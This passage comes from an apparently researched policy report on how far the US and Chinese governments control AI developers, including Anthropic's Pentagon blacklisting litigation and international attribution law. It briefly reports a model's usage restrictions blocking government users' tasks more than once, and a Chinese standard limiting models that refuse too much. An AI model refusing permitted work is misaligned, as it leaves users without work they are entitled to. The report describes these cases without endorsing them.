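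The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. This is a reasonable inference, though OpenAI has not said that fear of export controls affected its decision, and it might have agreed anyway. The think tank also sees a "stark contradiction" between the export controls and Section 3(c). They conflict in policy more than in law, because the Commerce Department did not rely on Section 3. A foreign government that read only the order would learn little about American control.

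### Party organisations inside Chinese companies

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members. Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities. By the party's count, 73% of private companies had a party organisation at the end of 2017.

A party committee's formal powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses and decides major questions. In a private one, it is supposed to promote party policy, supervise compliance with the law and lead the trade union, and it has no general right to decide business matters. Its secretary may be a senior manager, however, which makes the party's influence hard to separate from ordinary management.

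ByteDance's experience gives some idea of how a government can use regulation to direct a developer it does not own. In April 2018 Chinese regulators shut down one of the company's apps, a popular site for jokes, over vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen party work and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The company already had a party committee, but it changed its behaviour because regulators acted.

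There is little public evidence of what party organisations do at DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other young model developers. An inspector could reasonably ask whether the party secretary attends meetings about training runs. A party cell alone would not show that the state directs the company's research, because most sizeable private companies have one.

### Registering models before release

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must assess the service's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the service cannot open to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

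A technical standard published in February 2024 requires a company to test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The last requirement stops companies from passing by making a model refuse anything sensitive.

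China's testing system is compulsory, unlike the American one, and its main criteria are public. The Chinese tests mostly assess the content a model produces for the public, while the American benchmark measures whether a model can hack. Neither government's published rules require approval before training begins.

China's registration rules would leave a large gap for a treaty to fill, because they exempt research and internal use as long as the developer does not offer the service to the public in mainland China. A developer could train a very large model and use it privately for months without filing anything under these rules. The register would help an inspector find products, but it would not list training runs.

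### Computing power, travel and the sale of Manus

Chinese governments also influence developers through the supply of computing power. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers that help companies pay for AI training. The Cairo Review describes a larger effort in which the central government encourages state companies to build computing centres and plans a national system to monitor and distribute their capacity. But companies can decline a voucher, and DeepSeek had its own large stock of chips before it became famous.

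Import approvals are harder to avoid. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally allowed DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which are more powerful than most Chinese alternatives. A Chinese developer that needs Nvidia's chips therefore needs Beijing's permission to import them and Washington's permission for Nvidia to export them. Either government could slow a training run by withholding permission, without giving the developer any orders about its research.

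The limits on researchers' travel are less formal. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that the travelers might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to its parent company. Neither report describes a published rule, so it is hard to know how many people the limits affect or what happens to those who ignore them. The limits could matter to an international agreement if inspectors wanted to interview researchers outside China.

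Beijing acted more openly over Manus, a start-up whose AI agents carry out tasks such as research and coding. Manus built its product on models from Anthropic and others, so it was not a frontier developer. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase on 27 April and told the parties to withdraw from it.

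A Chinese founder therefore cannot assume that moving a company abroad ends Beijing's power over it. The founders' presence in China gave the authorities leverage that ownership records would not have shown. As with the Fable 5 restriction, the government invoked security powers, explained little in public, and acted against a private company's commercial plans. But the American restriction ended after 18 days, while the Chinese decision was a final prohibition.

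### Which developers are closer to the military?

The Cairo Review argues that Chinese AI laboratories are less involved with their military than American ones. It says there is no evidence of deep involvement by Chinese developers, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from several American companies. The public record of American involvement is substantial. Besides the contracts, a former director of the NSA joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and in June 2025 the US Army commissioned serving executives from OpenAI and Meta as lieutenant colonels in its reserve.

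The Pentagon keeps a list of companies it considers "Chinese military companies", often called the 1260H list after the section of law behind it. In January 2025 it added Tencent and CATL, which later became the two largest outside investors in DeepSeek's first funding round. China Mobile and China Telecom, which joined the second round, were already listed. Since the end of June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to contract directly with listed companies.

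The legal definition for this list includes companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users, so a company can qualify without selling weapons or working for the army. Certain kinds of government support can count as evidence of such a contribution. Tencent and CATL called their inclusion a mistake. If China applied a similarly broad definition to American companies, it could probably list every developer with a Pentagon contract.

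Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research helped to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It explains each decision in a sentence or two and does not publish most of its evidence, so a listing is better evidence of what American officials believe than of what the organisation did.

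In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official said the company's name appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records. Reuters could not verify the claim of direct help.

Procurement records can show that the Chinese army wants to use a DeepSeek model, but they do not prove that DeepSeek works for the army. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an army unit or contractor can run one without telling the company. In 2024 Reuters described a military chatbot that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's main research academy, had built from Meta's Llama model. Meta said that its terms forbade military use, and nobody took the chatbot as proof that Meta worked for the Chinese army.

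The Cairo Review's comparison therefore fairly describes the public evidence about the leading start-ups, but it is less reliable as an account of their actual military ties. The Pentagon announces many of its contracts, while much Chinese military purchasing is secret, so public records would show more American ties even if developers in the two countries were equally involved. The comparison also fits DeepSeek and Moonshot better than China's state-owned developers, whose owners can direct them to do government work.

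### Soft nationalization, steering or bargaining?

The Cairo Review describes three stages of soft nationalization in the United States that would come before any outright takeover. Developers would first give the government more information, then need its permission for some releases, and finally do classified work with government help getting chips and electricity. Events in 2025 and 2026 broadly followed this direction, but not this order. Some developers were on classified networks before the government restricted Fable 5 or delayed GPT-5.6, and the formal system for early access remained voluntary.

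Other observers think the government still leaves developers largely alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the September accord as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord supports that reading, since the companies hire their own auditors and the published terms include no penalty for breaking a promise. The Cairo Review expected the Fable 5 dispute to strengthen the case for a more formal review process with mandatory reporting, but by early December the administration had produced only a secret framework and voluntary deadlines.

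The essay calls China's approach "steering". It argues that another reason Beijing might avoid seizing companies is that it needs their engineers to stay and experiment. If officials took over a leading laboratory and its best researchers left, the state would own a weaker developer. The essay therefore predicts that Beijing will keep steering unless a crisis makes its existing tools seem inadequate.

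Both terms can make companies sound more passive than they are. In her 2024 book *High Wire*, Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as the product of interactions among the leadership, government agencies, companies and the public. For example, the April 2023 draft of China's rules for generative AI required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. After companies and academics objected, the final version asked developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research.

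American companies bargain too. Executives and investors from the AI industry were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it a combined $25 million, according to The Straits Times. Such donations suggest that firms also influence the state, though they do not prove that the companies bought lenient rules, and Trump had his own reasons for avoiding strict ones.

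In the few cases known in detail, the balance of power between governments and companies seems to depend on the issue. Companies in both countries did fairly well when officials were writing general rules, but worse when officials decided that a particular model or sale threatened national security. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to act within a day, and Meta could not complete its purchase of Manus. A developer may therefore look independent for years and lose that independence quickly in a crisis, which is also when other governments would most want to rely on its reports.

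Washington and Beijing are each unlikely to trust the other's developers. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already treat Anthropic's work with the NSA as proof that Washington will put security above a company's principles. American analysts often assume that China's private laboratories are effectively nationalised. The essay warns that each government could respond by tying its own developers more closely to the state, which the other would see as confirming its suspicions.

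## Can a developer refuse its own government?

One way to judge a developer's independence is to see what happens when it refuses something its government wants. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for two purposes, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. One federal court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon. No Chinese AI developer is known to have openly defied Beijing in a comparable way, so the evidence on China comes mainly from its intelligence law and older disputes with internet companies.

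Refusals are an imperfect test of a developer's independence from its government. Companies rarely publicise the requests they accept or quietly decline, so the known cases may be unusual. Turning down a military customer is also easier than disobeying an order to hide a training run from inspectors, and that second kind of refusal would matter more under an AI agreement.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

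American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the company's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch a strike by itself.

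These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or change a model it had delivered. The Pentagon accepted the arrangement for about two years and gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

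The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Officials also feared an interruption during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company for permission when it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

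### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a term for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second implied that it was essential to it.

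Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also ordered companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to military work.

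Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". But federal agencies had already begun to remove Claude, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company went to court on 9 March.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The act's strongest power lets the president order a company to accept a contract and to fill it before other customers' orders, if the work is necessary for national defence. The power covers services as well as goods. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

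The act does not let the government take over a company. Its original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953. Congress has to renew most of the remaining powers every few years.

It is unclear whether the act could have removed Anthropic's two restrictions. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms. The government could have replied that the rule covers ordinary commercial terms, such as price and payment, and was never meant to give suppliers a say over military operations. No court appears to have settled this.

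An order to change the model itself would have been harder to defend than an order to supply the existing Claude under new terms, which would have required no engineering. If the existing model still declined some tasks because of its training, Anthropic would have had to train a different one, and the same rules let a company reject orders for items it does not supply. Such an order might also raise free-speech objections. Apple raised them in 2016 when the FBI wanted new software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never ruled on them.

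The act is better suited to some other demands. A government that wanted its own large training run could use the priority power to get chips or data-centre capacity before commercial customers. That would direct a supplier's resources without changing its ownership, and a foreign inspector might not learn of the order.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress allows challenges to designations under the newer one only in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

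| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| General term for the harmful act | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Other measures under review | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

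In California, Judge Rita Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, under which a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, such as ending the contract.

Judge Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. The measures came the day after Amodei's statement, and the government repeatedly complained in official documents about the company's behaviour in the press. She found, too, that the government had failed to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors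 to cut all ties.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the wider wording of the 2018 law. The majority read "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense of arranging or controlling something skilfully, so a supplier could be a risk without any bad intent. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once. Judge Lin had found that in one such episode, at a public health agency, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

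The courts ruled differently on what a supply-chain risk is because they were applying different laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, and that this rejection was not protected speech. It also held that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections later. Part of this disagreement may come from the broader measures Judge Lin was reviewing, since a government-wide ban looks more like punishment than a purchasing decision does.

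The judges also emphasised different facts about the technology. Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's inability to alter a model that the military was already running. The Washington majority focused on new versions, because Anthropic's training shapes each one and the military cannot use old models forever. Both points are correct. The Pentagon tests every new model before using it, which reduces the risk of unwelcome surprises but may not catch every unusual refusal.

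Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that "manipulate" in the 2018 law referred to deliberate, deceptive acts, because it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or be labelled a threat.

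### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the executive's favour. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though the law's history pointed to a narrower meaning.

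Meanwhile, both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them, but other federal agencies can use it, and contractors can use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon. MeriTalk described much the same situation in April, after preliminary rulings in the two cases.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology after the blacklisting. Besides the NSA's reported use of Mythos, White House officials talked with Amodei in April about working together on the model. Judge Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Alternatively, some officials may have thought Mythos was too useful to give up, whatever Hegseth thought of the company.

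### China's duty to cooperate

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". They must also keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies seek necessary help from organisations and citizens. The Chinese verb it uses, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require".

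On paper, the law also limits the agencies' powers. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 lets people report officials who exceed their powers. Article 28 punishes obstruction of intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention, or more if the act is a crime. No article sets a penalty for refusing to help, and it is uncertain whether officials would treat a refusal as obstruction.

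Scholars and lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that the law shifted Chinese companies' duties from helping defend against spies to helping with spying. In a 2018 declaration for the telecoms company Huawei, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that the law did not let the government order a manufacturer to build secret access into its equipment and did not cover Huawei's foreign subsidiaries.

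Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that such arguments assume the Chinese state obeys its own legal limits, and that a company facing a determined security agency could not expect a court to protect it. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School wrote in 2024 that foreign critics often read too much into Article 7, but thought the argument over its wording mattered less than the authorities' practical power.

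Clarke and Daum therefore agree on the main point, although they read the text differently. Article 7 does not prove that DeepSeek or Moonshot has handed anything to an intelligence agency, and its limits are weak evidence that either company could refuse a request. The duty of secrecy would also bar a developer from telling an inspector that it had received one.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group

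Chinese companies sometimes resist their government. In 2018 China's central bank approved a consumer credit agency called Baihang, which was to collect borrowers' records from online lenders. An industry body that the central bank had set up owned 36% of Baihang, and eight companies, including affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent, owned 8% each. In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give Baihang their customers' loan data.

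The companies had a commercial reason to refuse, since the data helped them judge borrowers and Baihang would have shared it with competitors. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company refused publicly. The scheme also concerned financial regulation, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a security agency wanted the data.

Their success did not last. By September 2021 Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group had much less bargaining power, and that month its consumer credit service, Huabei, said it had begun sending borrowers' data to the central bank's credit database.

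Ant had planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise at least $34 billion, which would have been a world record for a share listing. On 24 October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a public speech. Regulators summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules that would have forced online lenders to put more of their own money into loans. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

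The regulators had good reason for concern, because Ant arranged an enormous volume of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, leaving banks with most of the risk. But officials had approved the listing only weeks earlier, and the timing suggests that Ma's speech affected their decision to suspend it. Ant did not challenge the suspension in court and agreed to restructure under central bank supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the company and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan that July. Ant now trains its own large language models.

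The nearest known example among frontier developers, DeepSeek, is less clear. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train a new model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek tried, but training repeatedly failed, so it went back to Nvidia chips for that work. It did not do what officials preferred, but the obstacle was technical.

### Four ways to compare the two systems

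| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can a firm say no? | Yes to contract terms, but not to a valid legal order | Sometimes, when the matter is commercial and leaders have not made it a priority |
| Can it say so publicly? | Usually, unless the order is secret | Rarely without serious risk |
| Can it go to court? | Yes, with mixed results | In theory, though seldom on security matters |
| Can it survive the cost? | Anthropic has so far | Ant did, after its founder lost control |

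American companies lose much of their freedom to refuse when the government uses secret legal powers. In 2007 Yahoo refused to hand over users' communications without individual warrants. A secret surveillance court ruled against it, and the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day until the company complied. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. Yahoo could at least argue its case before a judge, but a foreign observer at the time would have seen no sign of a dispute.

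Speaking out carries risks in both countries. Ma's speech came ten days before the suspension of Ant's listing, and Amodei's statement came one day before the federal ban. Amodei kept his position and went on criticising the government's case, whereas Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that American contractors could also become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

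The courts are the clearest difference. Anthropic obtained a temporary order against the measures in 17 days and a full judgment in under six months, and it may yet win the Washington case. Chinese companies can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but China's Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state such as defence and foreign affairs, and the Communist Party supervises the courts. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit even helped a Chinese company by applying its rules on advance notice to Hesai, a sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a military company.

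A developer that refuses its government needs other customers to survive. Anthropic estimated in court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's lawyers replied that the company was still growing, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because her temporary order had already blocked most of the measures. A developer that sold mainly to the military would probably have had to give in, and a smaller company that could not afford two lawsuits might have had to as well.

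### What a foreign government could infer

A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's refusal was real. The company lost contracts and risked far more, and a staged dispute would hardly have required the U.S. government to defend itself in two courts. This is good evidence that an American developer can publicly disagree with its government. If such a developer openly confirmed or denied a claim about its training runs, its answer would provide some evidence beyond the government's own statements.

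The same government should not conclude that Anthropic could prevent the United States from acquiring a military capability, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. The dispute also does not show that Anthropic would resist a binding order, since it shut off Fable 5 within a day when the Commerce Department told it to. If the Washington ruling stands, other developers will know that refusing a contract term can lead to a national security designation.

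An American official could infer from the Chinese cases that private companies have interests of their own and will protect them when the leadership is not paying close attention, so it would be wrong to treat every Chinese developer as an office of the state. But the official could not count on a developer to refuse a request the leadership considered important, or to disclose a refusal. Silence from DeepSeek might mean that Beijing had asked for nothing, that the company had refused, or that it had complied.

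An inspector would therefore have somewhat more reason to trust an American developer's word than a Chinese developer's in an ordinary dispute, where the company can speak and sue. That advantage shrinks when a government issues a secret security order, because a developer in either country could be prosecuted for telling foreign inspectors about it.

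## When does international law treat a company's acts as the state's?

International law usually does not treat a company's acts as the state's. It does so only if the company is part of the government, is using public powers that the law gives it, or is acting on the government's orders or under its control, or if the government later adopts the acts as its own. State ownership alone is not enough. Trade treaties use different tests, one of which depends mainly on ownership, so the same developer can be a state body under one treaty and a private company under another.

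### Four routes to attribution

The general rules come from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The commission is a group of legal experts that the United Nations set up to put international law into writing. Courts apply many of the articles as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The articles themselves are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly has only taken note of them. The US government has accepted that parts of the articles may be customary law, but has argued that the finer distinctions in Articles 5 to 8 are unsettled.

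Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and local governments, and any other body that has this status under the country's own law. An AI laboratory inside a defence ministry would be an organ, but one that the government set up as a separate company probably would not. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, from the Berne Union, an association of export-credit insurers, suggests asking how far the company is integrated into the state's overall structure.

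Article 5 covers bodies outside the government, including private companies, but only when they use governmental authority that the law has given them. The commission's commentary, in an extract from IHRDA, an African human rights institute, gives as examples private guards who discipline prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration or quarantine checks. A private developer might qualify if a law let it license other companies' models. Training a model for sale, even a very powerful one, would not normally count as using governmental authority.

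Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of an organ or an Article 5 body acting in its official role, even if that body disobeys the government. For example, the state could not avoid responsibility for a state laboratory's forbidden training run by proving that the director had ignored instructions.

Article 8 applies to any person or company, private or state-owned, that is in fact acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Those instructions, or that direction or control, must relate to the particular act. If a ministry tells a private developer to train a certain model in secret, that training run counts as the state's act, but the developer's other work does not.

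Under Article 11, a state is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. In the best-known example, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held that it had become an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone would not usually be enough. If a government discovered an illegal training run and only congratulated the company, it might not have adopted the conduct, but it probably would have if it took over the model and declared the project its own.

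Under the commission's commentary on Article 5, neither the state's share of a company's capital nor its ownership of the company's assets decides whether the company's acts count as the state's. The commentary on Article 8 initially treats state companies as separate from the state, but allows attribution where a government used its ownership to bring about a particular result. For example, a secret training run could be attributed to the state if government directors voted to start it, because the government would have used its shares to order the run. Owning the shares and having those directors approve the annual accounts would not be enough.

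### The effective control test

The main case on control concerned the contras, US-backed rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Nicaragua wanted the United States held responsible for the contras' killings and kidnappings. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force.

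The court first considered whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily that they were in effect one of its organs. A committee of the US Congress had written in 1983 that the only control the United States could exercise was to stop its aid. The judges accepted that the power to stop aid gave the United States potential control, but found too little evidence that it had used that control in all fields. The contras were reportedly still fighting after October 1984, when Congress no longer authorised military aid, which suggested that they could survive without it.

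The United States might still have been responsible for particular crimes, but the court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The contras could have committed the crimes on their own initiative, so funding, training, selecting targets, planning the whole operation and having general control over a highly dependent force were not enough.

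The mining of Nicaragua's ports shows what kind of evidence would be enough to attribute an act to a state. According to the International Court of Justice's short summary of its judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the American president authorised a government agency to lay the mines, and people paid by the agency laid them on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents. The court attributed the mining to the United States. It also held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming and training the contras, whoever was responsible for the contras' crimes.

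A government that funds a developer, supplies its chips and sets its research priorities has a relationship with it much like the one the United States had with the contras. To attribute a particular training run to that government, a court would want evidence closer to that for the mining of Nicaragua's harbours, such as proof that the government ordered the training and its officials supervised it.

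The court confirmed this approach in a case about the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. Bosnia argued that the government in Belgrade was responsible. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and had paid some of their officers. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), this support did not put their army in "complete dependence" on Belgrade. Bosnia therefore had to prove instructions or effective control for each operation in which the crimes took place, and it could not. The evidence indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. The court still found that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent the genocide.

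Much of the difficulty is getting evidence. For charges as grave as genocide, the International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" proof, including proof of attribution. Yet the accused government usually holds the documents that would show who gave the orders. In its genocide case against Serbia, Bosnia twice asked the court to obtain unedited copies of certain documents, and the court granted neither request. A court might accept weaker proof that a state broke a limit on computing power. But it would still need evidence connecting the government to the training run that exceeded the limit, and the messages between a ministry and a developer could well be secret.

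Other tribunals have been more flexible. In 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, which the International Court of Justice later rejected for questions of state responsibility. According to Lexology, a legal information service, investment tribunals often look at a company's ownership, financing and management when they apply Article 8. In *Bayindir v Pakistan*, a dispute over a motorway contract, the tribunal suggested that economic cases might require less control than cases about armed force. If an AI treaty did not specify a test, arbitrators would have to choose one, and they could follow that example.

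### The WTO's "public body" test

Trade law has a similar problem, because governments can subsidise an industry through companies they own. Under the World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement, financial help can count as a subsidy if it comes from a government or "any public body", or if a government "entrusts or directs" a private company to provide it. Other countries may respond to harmful subsidies with extra import duties.

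The United States imposed such duties on Chinese steel pipe and tube, woven sacks and off-road tyres. The Commerce Department found that the manufacturers had received subsidised steel, rubber and petrochemicals from state companies. It treated these suppliers as public bodies mainly because the Chinese government owned most of their shares.

The American lawyers defended a test based on ownership and control. They argued that without it, a government could use its companies to do what the treaty forbade it to do itself, and could instruct them secretly. They also argued that China's narrower definition would make "public body" mean the same as "government", and so redundant. A first panel of judges agreed that any entity under government control was a public body.

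China appealed, and the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, reversed that finding in *United States* (2011). It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. A majority shareholding does not by itself show that the government really controls a company's conduct, let alone that it has given the company public authority. The judges noted that this definition of a public body matched the essence of Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

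The judges gave two answers to the American worry about evasion. The subsidy agreement already covered private companies acting under government direction, and judges could not interpret a treaty by assuming that one side was trying to cheat. Given the second answer, judges may not read a safeguard into an AI agreement later. If its drafters fear that governments will hide training runs inside nominally independent companies, they need to address that in the text.

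The Appellate Body said that many formal signs of government control, together with evidence that the government has used that control in a meaningful way, may be enough to show that a company has government authority, even if no law expressly grants it. The United States lost on the industrial suppliers because the Commerce Department had asked about ownership but had not sought the other relevant information. But it won on China's state-owned commercial banks. Chinese law required them to lend according to the needs of the national economy and under the guidance of state industrial policy, and the government appointed the chief executives at their head offices.

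In earlier cases the Commerce Department considered five factors: government ownership, government officials on the board, government control over the company's activities, pursuit of government policy, and creation by statute. These factors would be sensible to consider for an AI developer too, although some companies pursue a government's policy simply because it is profitable.

The dispute continued after 2011. In *United States*, a WTO case that began in 2012, China challenged an American presumption that majority state ownership made a company a public body unless someone showed otherwise, and a WTO panel ruled in China's favor on this point. In January 2020 the United States, the European Union and Japan jointly complained that the Appellate Body's definition of a public body weakened the subsidy rules. *What Is a ‘Public Body’ for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy*, a trade-law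 article on the 2011 ruling, doubts that the new test greatly narrowed the rules' coverage. The result for the banks supports that view, since the United States could still win when it had gathered enough evidence.

### The CPTPP's majority test

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, has a simpler definition. Its chapter on state companies comes from the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed but withdrew from in 2017. Matsushita and Lim's *Taming Leviathan as Merchant* says the changes made after the withdrawal left the chapter largely intact. China has applied to join the CPTPP.

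According to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, a state-owned enterprise is one that is principally engaged in commercial activities and in which a government does at least one of the following:

- directly owns more than 50% of the share capital
- controls more than 50% of the votes through ownership interests
- can appoint a majority of the board

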